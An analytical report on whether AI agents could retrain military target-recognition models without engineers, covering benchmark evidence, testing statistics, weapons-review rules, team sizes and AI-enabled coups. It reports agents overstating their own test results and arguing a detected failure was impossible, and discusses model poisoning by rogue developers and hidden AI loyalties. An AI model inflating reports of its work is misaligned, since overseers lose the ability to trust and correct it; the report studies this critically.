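| Share of errors noticed | One update without error | A year of 26 updates without error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.5% |
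| Half | 90% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 54% |
| All | 99.6% | 90% |

The swapped label codes in the landmine dataset were harder to notice than a crash, because training and testing ran normally and only gave low scores. The errors that remain after retries are therefore mostly ones that don't crash the program, and finding them requires testing.

Second attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. In MLE-bench, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance in every competition, eight of them would have produced at least one medal in 1 − 0.831⁸ = 77% of competitions, but the actual figure was 34.1%. The agent could solve some competitions and kept failing others. An agent that cannot work out why a detector misses howitzers under camouflage nets will probably still fail on the eighth attempt. The 34.1% also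 counts a competition as a success if any of the eight attempts would have earned a medal, and identifying that attempt required the true answers.

### Conditions that no benchmark covers

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their competitions come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and a defined measure of success, whereas in real AI development working out the data and the measure is part of the problem. A drone unit's footage comes from several kinds of camera and has missing records and disputed labels. The nearest evidence on this sort of work comes from Epoch, which gave agents its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded the results as it would an employee's work. The agents had to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65%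 on average in October. In a later test with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met the standard for employees. Few of those tasks resemble retraining, so the scores show only that success on benchmarks does not carry over fully to ordinary work.

An agent in a benchmark also learns at the start that there is a problem, what the data are and how it will be graded. When Russia begins to paint its trucks, a drone unit sees only that its detector finds fewer of them, which could equally mean that fewer trucks are on the road.

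No one in these tests works against the agent. A Kaggle dataset is fixed, but an enemy can plant decoys where drones will film them, so the agent collects misleading examples even when it follows a sensible procedure. An enemy who learned how often the agent retrained could also change its patterns just after each update.

The tests are also short. MLE-bench gives agents one day, and Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs six, including a one-day extension. The scaffold bug reset the agents' sessions 5 times in one of those runs and 14 times in the other, even after the researchers had patched the software so that the agents could resume. Over several months, a unit would face expired passwords, full disks, new camera formats and software updates, and a single fault that the agent could not repair would stop the model updates.

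A trial could cover all of this without a war. Over six months, one team would disguise vehicles on a test range, choosing its own dates and designs. An agent would maintain a detector using drone footage, with no engineer and no notice of the changes. Engineers would maintain a second detector from the same footage for comparison. The trial would measure the retraining delay, recall on each new disguise, false alarms on civilian vehicles and how often a person had to step in.

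### What agents can do of the seven jobs

| Job | Closest evidence | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Kirgis and colleagues, question on distribution shift | Failed, and argued that it was impossible |
| Choose data | Kirgis and colleagues, both questions | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Set labelling rules | No agent benchmark | Untested |
| Train and shrink | Chan and colleagues; Kirgis and colleagues | Weak in 2024, ran hundreds of experiments unaided in 2026 |
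| Test and set the threshold | Owen and Bye | Ran the tests, but overstated the results |
| Release | No agent benchmark | Untested |
| Repair the pipeline | Kirgis and colleagues | Fixed crashed machines, did not replace a failing plan |

Training is the job an army could most safely hand over to AI agents now, because it is mostly code and crashes or bad scores show up quickly. Shrinking a model to fit a drone's chip is similar work, but none of these trials included it.

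The agent's poor choice of data is a serious weakness, because earlier experiments found that the variety of the training pictures matters more than their number. Kirgis and colleagues cite a separate open-ended experiment, by the group AI Village, in which poor data selection was again a main failure. An analyst who knows the vehicles but has no training in machine learning could choose the data for the agent and write the labelling rules. The work would then need engineers less, but it would still need people.

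The inflated write-ups are the finding most relevant to the release decision. An agent that both trains a model and reports on it has a score to improve, and it can inflate that score in the report without improving the model. Having a separate program hold the test pictures and compute the score removes part of the problem, but the pictures may no longer resemble the enemy's vehicles.

Agents are already good at pipeline repairs such as finding a missing directory or a broken script. The Avengers team made a very different kind of repair when it switched from road cameras to drone video, because nothing in its software had broken. In the trials of Kirgis and colleagues, neither agent started again, although both could have done so at any point and had plenty of time and more than half of their model budget left.

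## What testing can establish without human testers

AI agents have overstated their own results, so an army that wanted to update targeting models without engineers would need automatic tests that the agent cannot influence. How much those tests can establish depends on how many independent examples they contain and whether they include the enemy's latest disguises.

### How many trials it takes

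Suppose a team shows a detector n civilian trucks and it flags none of them as military. If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. A hundred trials without an error therefore show only that the error rate is below about 3%, at that confidence level. Each error observed raises the number of trials needed to establish the same bound.

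| Errors seen | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |

Even 0.1% may be too high. A fleet of drones that passed 20,000 civilian trucks a month would flag about 20 of them.

Recall needs a different calculation, because a detector that misses a fifth of all tanks will never have a long run without a miss. If it finds a share r of n tanks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). At 80% recall, a margin of 5 points requires 246 sightings, about ten times the 24 photographs per vehicle type that Stein and colleagues used for training. A unit that sees six newly netted tanks a day would need 41 days to collect them. If the opponent changes nets every 14 days, the unit gets 84 sightings per cycle and can measure recall only to within about 9 points, even if it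 uses every picture for testing and none for training.

It is much easier to show that a new model beats the old one. Suppose the old model finds 15 of 30 netted tanks, and the new one finds the same 15 and 9 more. If the models were equally good, the chance that all nine differences would favour the new one is 1 in 512. At six sightings a day, the unit has its 30 tanks after five days. A program could run this comparison and release the better model without anyone knowing exactly how good it is. The program would also have to test both models on civilian traffic, because a model might find more tanks simply by flagging more of everything. Footage of civilian traffic is plentiful, and civilians do not disguise their vehicles to fool the detector.

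### Why 1,000 frames may count as 11

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are so alike that errors come in runs. Statisticians correct for this with

independent trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames from each pass over a vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a pass, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong). Ten passes of 100 frames each, with ρ at 0.9, give 1,000/90.1, or about 11 independent trials. If all 11 are free of errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 24%, whereas 1,000 independent trials without errors would lower that limit to 0.3%.

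A program that counts every frame as an independent test will greatly overstate how certain its results are, unless someone has recorded which frames belong together. Ten trucks on the same road on the same sunny afternoon are not fully independent either. All the frames from a flight also have to go into either the training set or the test set, because splitting them at random would test the model on near-copies of its training pictures.

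### The validation set and who keeps it current

A large test set can't establish that a detector will recognize a new disguise unless the set includes that disguise. A detector could identify green trucks without error in 3,000 trials and still miss every striped one.

Adding a few new pictures doesn't solve the problem if the program reports a single score. Suppose a detector finds the truck in 90% of 3,000 old pictures and in none of 30 new ones. Its overall score falls by less than a point, to 89.1%. The program has to score each disguise separately, so somebody has to identify each disguise and mark the pictures that show it.

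The Avengers team's validation set shows the same tank under different coverings, so a lower score under one covering suggests that the covering caused the drop. Several pictures of one tank are weak evidence about other tanks, so the set needs many vehicles under each covering. It can include only disguises that the team has seen or imagined.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says it continuously adds new combat data to the 5 million Avengers frames, but adding data does not by itself keep a validation set current. Someone has to recognise a new disguise, find out what was underneath, and set some of the pictures aside before anyone trains on them. Finding out what was underneath usually takes outside evidence, such as a wreck or footage from another drone. Drone crews and analysts can do most of this without knowing machine learning. They could also paint a captured truck in the new pattern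 and film it in many places, which would provide correctly labelled test pictures within days.

For American systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns this work to designated people. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include both familiar and new kinds of examples. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" (a person or body, not an AI) to help maintain it, and the test team must include experts in AI.

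Keeping the test set secret matters even more when an AI agent is the developer, because an agent can keep trying. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the agent submits 20 independently trained bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The people who hold the test set therefore also have to limit the number of attempts.

### Tests that run by themselves

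A regression test runs each new model on stored pictures of everything earlier versions could recognise, and blocks the release if a score falls too far. It can catch forgetting and the damage from shrinking a model to fit a small chip, but not failures on anything missing from the stored pictures. A person also has to decide how large a fall to allow. Scores can vary by two or three points between identical training runs, so a limit of one point would block many good updates, while a limit of ten would let serious losses through.

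Replaying recorded flights tests the model on long stretches of footage without any target. If it raises no false alarms on 400 recorded flights over different ground, the 3/n rule puts its false-alarm rate below 0.75% per flight. But if the new model would have steered the drone towards a different object, the recording doesn't show what the camera would have seen next. Replay therefore suits software that searches video for analysts better than software that steers a drone.

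A simulated drone can fly wherever the model steers it, and the simulator can create rare or dangerous situations on demand. But 3,000 simulated flights without an error put an upper limit only on the error rate in the simulator. The real error rate can be much higher. For example, a detector that Fokkinga and colleagues trained only on rendered pictures scored 26.6% on real photographs. If the same software made the training pictures, the model may also have learned the software's flaws, which would inflate its score in the simulator. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to validate the simulation, and they need real flights to do that.

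Tesla ran its new driving model silently in customers' cars before relying on it. An army could likewise run a new detector beside the old one and show operators only the old one's results. This tests the new model on what the enemy is doing now, without risk, but three days of silent running would lengthen a 7-day retraining delay to 10 days. Against an opponent who changes every 14 days, the model would then be current 29% of the time instead of 50%. A small attack drone may not have room for two models, so the test would have to run on the ground, using whatever video got through the jamming. Silent running also shows only where the models differ, so someone still has to find out which is right.

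Differential testing treats disagreement between models as a sign of a fault. Suppose two models each miss 20% of tanks under camouflage nets. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 32% of the tanks and both miss 4%. If they learned from the same pictures and miss exactly the same tanks, they never disagree, so the test finds none of the misses. Agreement is weak evidence that the models are right unless they have different designs and training data. Disagreement is more useful because it shows people which pictures to check.

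Strike video provides feedback from the battlefield, and Ukrainian specialists already use it to confirm thousands of hits a day. It can show that an object the model marked was a truck, but it seldom shows what the model wrongly ignored. Suppose a model marks 500 vehicles and the specialists confirm that 450 were military, so its precision is 90%. The strike videos would be the same whether the model overlooked 100 other military vehicles, which would make its recall 82%, or 450, which would make it 50%.

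The video may not show who was hit, either. An attack drone's video ends at impact, and footage of a burning van does not show whether it carried soldiers or a family. Unless another drone keeps filming or someone reaches the site, specialists may record a wrong strike as a confirmed hit. If the pipeline uses confirmed hits as labels, the next model will be trained on that error.

Live trials of the whole weapon could answer some of these questions, but when a model is retrained often, each trial soon becomes only indirect evidence about the current version. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from particular tests. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that the performance of opaque AI components is unknown in untested scenarios.

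### Retesting rules and weapons reviews

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. An essay from AFCEA, an American association for military communications, argues that the directive requires extensive testing after any software change, and that the Pentagon should drop the requirement so that weapons can benefit from machine learning. The 2023 text is more flexible, because testers decide what is appropriate and could approve routine retraining with mostly automatic tests. The directive also requires testers to show, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that developers can reprogram it fast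 enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval does not cover them. Whether a retrained model needs a new review therefore depends largely on how broadly the officials worded that approval. If they approved attacks on military trucks in any paint, the approval would cover a model retrained on striped trucks, but it might not if they assumed standard colours.

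Whether retraining changes a weapon's "algorithms" is also debatable. The Department of Defense testing manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when it runs on data. By that definition, running the same training process on new pictures changes the model but not the algorithm.

Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, such as drones with last-mile guidance, are exempt from the senior review but not from the testing rules. The directive covers only weapons, which probably excludes software that only finds targets in video for analysts. In urgent cases, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review, but the testing rules still apply. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

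The directive requires a separate legal review, which must cover the law of war, when a military department buys or modifies such a weapon. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members, including Ukraine and Russia, to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Neither text specifies whether a retrained model counts as a modification or a new weapon. If every update counted, a unit that retrained every two weeks would need 26 legal reviews a year. Lawyers could instead approve a range of updates in advance, but they would then rely on automatic tests to check that each update stayed within that range.

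The American rules don't bind the Ukrainian and Russian forces, which probably retrain their targeting AI most often. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, although humans in its forces made the decisions to attack.

### Faster releases and a smaller testing office

American rules are changing too. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that adversaries could trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Manipulation is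 a particular danger for a weapon that retrains on battlefield data, because the enemy can influence that data.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing, decides what further tests a changed weapon needs. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June a Senate committee approved a draft law that would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries that adapt. The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could include some errors that aren't visible in strike video, but only if someone notices and reports them.

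Other measures aim to speed up releases. Procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

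The government also plans to introduce independent evaluation, standard test methods and a dedicated test range, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for 2026 requires a standard assessment framework for the AI models that the Pentagon uses. Shared tests would let a small staff check many models. If the budget cut goes through while releases speed up, the Pentagon will have to rely more on automatic tests, even where those tests work poorly.

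### Accuracy and the choice of targets

All these tests measure how well a model's output matches the labels, and people decide beforehand which labels count as targets. The Russian drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly carried software trained to recognise propane tanks. Even a perfect test score on propane tanks would not have shown that the gas station was a lawful target.

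The Department of Defense directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A program can count these errors only if someone has stated what the intended targets were. The directive also treats a type of vehicle as too broad to be a selected target, so when an operator launches a drone to attack any T-72 it finds, the operator has chosen a type and the software selects the tank.

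Under the law of war, an object can be a military target because of what it is, as with a tank, or because of how the enemy uses it, as with a delivery van full of shells. An image can be enough to identify the tank, but it may not show how the enemy is using the van.

Some updates that look like repairs change what counts as a target. If an engineer or an agent adds the phrase "truck with black and white stripes" to recover lost recall, the software starts to treat paint as evidence that a truck is military. Changing the confidence threshold raises a similar problem. Suppose a model finds 60 of 100 army trucks and flags 1 of 1,000 civilian trucks at one threshold, but finds 80 and flags 10 at a lower one. Testing can measure these rates, but it can't determine whether finding 20 more army trucks justifies flagging nine more civilian ones.

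AI could do part of this work. Software can apply a written rule to every object it detects, and a language model could draft the rules, identify cases they don't cover and check each update for new classes. AI might be more consistent than tired officers. An army could test it on settled cases by comparing its answers with those of experienced military lawyers. Where the lawyers disagree, or where the question is how much risk to civilians to accept, there is no agreed answer to score against. If an army used AI in those cases, the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and accepted its answers would have made the decision in advance.

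A commander could also tell an AI system to win the war and let it choose the targets, with no person deciding which vehicles count. Nothing technical rules this out, but no test could show that the system had chosen well, and a ruler who feared disobedience would have good reason to keep control of the target list. The choice of targets is therefore more likely to pass to fewer people than to be fully automated.

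Those people could be very few, because the list needs to change less often than the model. If an army repaints a familiar truck, the model needs retraining, but no one has to make a new decision about targets as long as the model does not come to rely on the paint. Switching from army trucks to civilian vans would require a new decision. When pilots mark each target, each pilot makes part of the decision and can decline. If the software selects targets from a list, one official could decide for every drone in the army. Automatic tests would then confirm only that the model follows the list, so a model that reliably found school buses would pass if the list included them.

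## How small a trusted team could be

One official could decide the target list for every drone in an army, but the list is useful only while the models can recognise the targets on it. The people who keep the models current therefore have some power over that official. Their power depends on how many people the work requires and how easily others could do it.

### Published head counts

Public accounts of Ukraine's Avengers and Zvook teams describe their methods but not how many people are on each team. Companies that sell surveillance software rarely separate engineers from labellers and testers when they publish staff numbers.

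The best-described American case is the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Just under half of the companies the paper identified had fewer than 500 employees. ECS Federal recruited and dropped the others as needed, MORSE Corporation ran the testing, and Palantir supplied the user interface. They built, tested and released new versions in 90-day cycles.

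These numbers count the companies the army chose to involve, which may be more than the work required. At times the army gave the same task to several companies so that they would compete. Soldiers also did some of the monitoring. They noticed when an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and sometimes switched off algorithms that had lost accuracy.

Better figures exist for the people who use such software. Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar's company sells the software, and planning is only one part of a strike.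 But if the figures are roughly right, an army could soon have more people maintaining its targeting software than planning strikes with it.

### An estimate from the seven jobs

Suppose a state already has working detectors, a large labelled collection and a pipeline, and its opponent introduces new disguises every two weeks. Each employee works 80 hours in each two-week period.

In the low case, the state runs five models and faces one new disguise per cycle. Twenty-four pictures are enough to train a model to recognize it, as in the experiment by Stein and colleagues, and AI agents do the training. In the high case, the state runs 20 models and faces five new disguises per cycle. Each disguise requires 2,000 pictures, in line with Humphreys's estimate of thousands, and engineers do the training.

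At 35 seconds per box, labelling takes 14 minutes in the low case and 97 hours in the high case. The other hours in the table are assumptions, because no army has published such figures.

| Job | Who does it | Low case, hours per cycle | High case, hours per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Analysts | 20 | 160 |
| Choose data | Analysts | 20 | 160 |
| Set rules and label | Analysts and labellers | 10 | 160 |
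| Train and shrink | Engineers | 5 (1 per model) | 160 (8 per model) |
| Test and set the threshold | Testers | 20 (4 per model) | 320 (16 per model) |
| Release | Testers | 5 (1 per model) | 40 (2 per model) |
| Repair the pipeline | Engineers | 80 | 240 |
| Total | | 160 | 1,240 |

The low case adds up to two full-time jobs, and about half of that work is keeping an engineer available for repairs. Two people would be too few, because people fall ill and developers should not test their own work. Two engineers, two testers and two analysts make a team of six. The high case requires five engineers, five testers and six analysts and labellers. Doubling each group to cover shifts and absences gives 32 people, ten of them engineers.

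Cutting the number of models from 20 to five lowers the high case from 15.5 full-time jobs to 10.6. The opponent's speed matters more. If new disguises came every week and repair work stayed the same, the high case would rise to 28 jobs and the low case to three.

The low figure for data work could be right, since Robicheaux and colleagues needed only 17 hours to label, review and prepare each of their datasets. But those datasets contained tidy peacetime pictures, and large organisations can use far more labour. Tesla had 675 labellers, and an American agency planned to spend $708 million on labelling, though both wanted models for many more situations and kept enlarging their collections.

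The estimate also excludes the work of building the collection. A ruler who inherits a collection as large as Ukraine's needs far fewer people than a ruler who starts without one. The estimate doesn't count drone crews, radio engineers or the specialists who check strike videos either.

### What a refusal does to a model

If engineers stop retraining a targeting model, it keeps running but gets worse as its targets change. A ruler could put up with that for some time, whereas soldiers who refuse to fire stop the shooting at once.

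A coup can succeed or fail within days, which is less time than Zvook needs to record a new type of drone. The plotters could use whatever models were already working, so the engineers' consent would hardly matter. Their consent would matter more in a long war, or to a ruler who had to watch an unwilling population for years.

An engineer who stays in the job can do more damage than one who leaves, for instance by mislabelling some of the training pictures. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised a similar worry about a large language model, saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Independent testers with their own pictures might discover such sabotage in a detector, but in a team of six the saboteur might know which pictures they use.

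### Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Google began working on Project Maven around 2017, but employees protested against helping the military analyse drone footage. Google declined to renew the contract in 2018, after what Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) calls a damaging internal fight. Palantir inherited the project, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. But in Probasco's account, ECS Federal managed a changing group of companies, and Palantir only later became its equal as a lead contractor.

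In 2026 the company Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its Claude model. Claude was for a time the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Palantir had built it into Maven. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

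In January, American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the operation. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael said on a podcast that the question made the Pentagon's leaders realise how much they depended on a single supplier, whose software might refuse a request during the next operation.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth allowed six months for the handover, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying that swapping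 the models is simple. The slow part was replacing everything people had built around Claude, and passing security reviews.

On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but BBC sources said Claude was still being actively used for data analysis the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). The switch took about seven months. Sankar said it had no operational impact, though Palantir has an interest in showing that its customers can switch models easily.

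The two refusals moved the work to other companies. Google itself now supplies some of the models the Pentagon uses in place of Claude. Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the terms. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's conditions, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics work at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement on 7 March, and Ma's article mentions no change afterward.

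The government also punished the company that refused. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm were replacing Claude in their defence work. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation in September by two votes to one. A judge in a separate case had ruled against the government in August, and that decision still stood. Other suppliers now know that they can lose more than one contract by refusing.

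Claude summarised information for analysts and did not control weapons, so the case is only indirect evidence about target recognition. A team that maintains detectors may be harder to replace, because its members know why they wrote each labelling rule and which old disguises still cause trouble. If replacing them also took seven months, and the opponent changed something every 42 days, the army would fall five changes behind. The Pentagon could also keep using Claude during the handover, including in the war with Iran, whereas engineers who walked out would not stay to help their successors.

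The United States could also choose among many suppliers. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals were calling small defence AI companies. In a country with only one capable team, that team's refusal could stop retraining for much longer.

### Fewer people with more leverage each

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove an old check on rulers. Leaders who want to seize or keep power by force have always needed many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI did their work, a leader would need to control only the AI. The leader might build an AI workforce loyal to one person, or hide such a loyalty in systems that others use. A small group might also gain sole access to some AI abilities.

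Automated retraining would remove one group whose refusal could matter. A ruler could choose a few people for their loyalty much more carefully than a few thousand, though each of those few might have more leverage because nobody else could do their jobs.

A simple calculation compares the two effects. Suppose that an engineer, a tester and an analyst are all essential, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing a particular order, such as adding civilian vans to the target list. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses and stops the work is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%. With two people in each role, the work stops only if both people in the same role refuse, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.1²)³ = 3%. The table repeats the calculation for people the ruler has vetted, each with a 2% chance of refusing.

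| Team | Someone refuses | Work stops | Someone refuses, vetted team | Work stops, vetted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, one per role | 27% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| 6 people, two per role | 47% | 3% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 32 people, at least ten per role | 97% | Almost never | 48% | Almost never |

With one spare person in each role, team members lose most of their power to stop the work by refusing to do it. But a larger team is more likely to include someone who objects and could warn others or leak the order. A ruler would prefer three people if secrecy were the main concern, or six or more if the main fear were that the team would refuse to work.

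People don't decide independently, though. Google's employees protested together, and colleagues who trust one another may all refuse at once. The chance of a stoppage in a six-person team could be much higher than 3%.

Working closely with users can also make engineers more willing to do the work. Probasco describes Palantir engineers who joined the 18th Airborne Corps in exercises and on deployments abroad and became more attached to its mission and soldiers. Some companies worked for the corps at a loss, partly because they believed in the project. A ruler may find enough people who agree with the cause without having to force anyone.

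Relying on AI creates another risk for the ruler. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they can't easily use humans to control it. An agent that chooses the data, retrains the detector and reports the score is harder to check than a detector that only finds trucks and has no aims of its own. Agents have already overstated their results in tests. If the ruler dismissed the testers to reduce the number of people who could refuse, nobody would be left to notice an overstated score.

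### Companies that supply the agents

The low case assumes that AI agents do the training. A ruler who replaced ten engineers with an agent that runs on its developer's computers would depend on that developer. The developer could cut off access, as SpaceX did when it blocked Russian users from Starlink. It could also see what the ruler asked for and train the agent to refuse some requests. The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations.

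Customers can reduce that dependence by using several suppliers, just as a second engineer reduces dependence on the first. Michael said of the AI companies, "I want all of them", because the Pentagon needed a substitute for each. By October the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, remove the dependence almost entirely, because nobody can withdraw a copy that already runs on the user's own computers. The Pentagon's new set of models includes one, Nvidia's Nemotron. CSIS reports that Russia builds its AI applications on Western open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The user still has to own enough computers and fix any faults itself. An open-weight agent doesn't have to match the best hosted one, because fine-tuning a standard detector is much easier than research.

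An AI agent's built-in refusals are also a weak safeguard for this work. Retraining a detector on pictures of trucks is the same task whether a farm or an army will use the result, so the agent may not be able to tell that it should refuse.

Governments can try to restrict the chips instead. CSIS identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian drones, more than half of them from companies based in the United States. The components reached Russia despite sanctions and export controls. A small training effort needs few chips, so it is even harder to cut off.

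However, access to a model is not enough to automate the work. In September 2026 an American official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, could not build agents on it. The official could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what took four hours on government systems. So an army might need engineers to connect agents to its data before the agents could replace any engineers.

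### Russia's 15,500 graduates

Russia's AI strategy, updated in February 2024, aims to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. This target is weak evidence about how many engineers military retraining will need, because the strategy covers the whole economy and also aims to make 95% of priority industries highly ready to use AI. The strategy also predates agents that can run hundreds of training experiments unaided, so the government may need fewer specialists than it planned for, though it could find new uses for them as each one gets more done.

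According to CSIS, Russia expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030, about 65 times the number of AI graduates it plans to produce each year. Presumably these specialists will build, fly and repair drones for civilian as well as military use, and few will train models.

The plan would also make each engineer easier to replace. If the number of graduates rose by the same amount each year, Russia would produce about 83,000 between 2022 and 2030. If one in 100 were both skilled and loyal enough to maintain targeting models, there would be 830 candidates for the ten engineering posts in the high case. Many graduates may emigrate or prefer better-paid civilian jobs, but the government could lose most of the 830 and still fill the posts.

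### Policing a population at home

Citizens have fewer ways to hide from a government that watches them than an army has to hide from its enemy. Most people can't repaint a fleet of vehicles, test disguises against a copy of the police's software or agree on a new trick every two weeks. They can cover their faces, but the government can ban masks, as Hong Kong did during the protests of 2019. The government also already has labelled pictures, since every identity card links a face to a name. Police cameras mostly stay in place and keep their recordings.

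If losses grew a hundred times more slowly, the formula for the best retraining interval would give one ten times as long, and the retraining work would fall to a tenth. In the high case, update work would fall from 1,000 hours per two weeks to 100. Adding 240 hours of repairs would bring the total to 340 hours, or just over four full-time jobs before cover.

A population's appearance can also change quickly, as when people began wearing masks in 2020. Protesters who all changed their appearance in the same week could gain some time before developers caught up, but probably less than an army that kept changing.

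Governments can use the same team for war and policing. CSIS found that Russia's most successful military use of AI came from companies that also sell to civilian customers, because those companies can keep retraining their models on data from civilian and security uses. Engineers hired to maintain traffic cameras could later find themselves maintaining a system for tracking dissidents, with almost no change in their daily work.

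Engineers may also refuse domestic work more often. An engineer willing to help strike an invading army may not want to help track neighbours, and the people being watched may include the engineer's own family. Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance covered Americans, and the terms OpenAI changed after the criticism were about surveillance.

After a system recognises someone, officers still have to go to the address, make the arrest and guard the prisoner. In a police state that relies on arrests, these officers would far outnumber the six to 32 people who maintain the models, and the effect would be immediate if the officers refused to work. Armed drones that could act on a match without an officer would remove most of that protection, leaving the maintainers among the few people whose refusal could still weaken the system.
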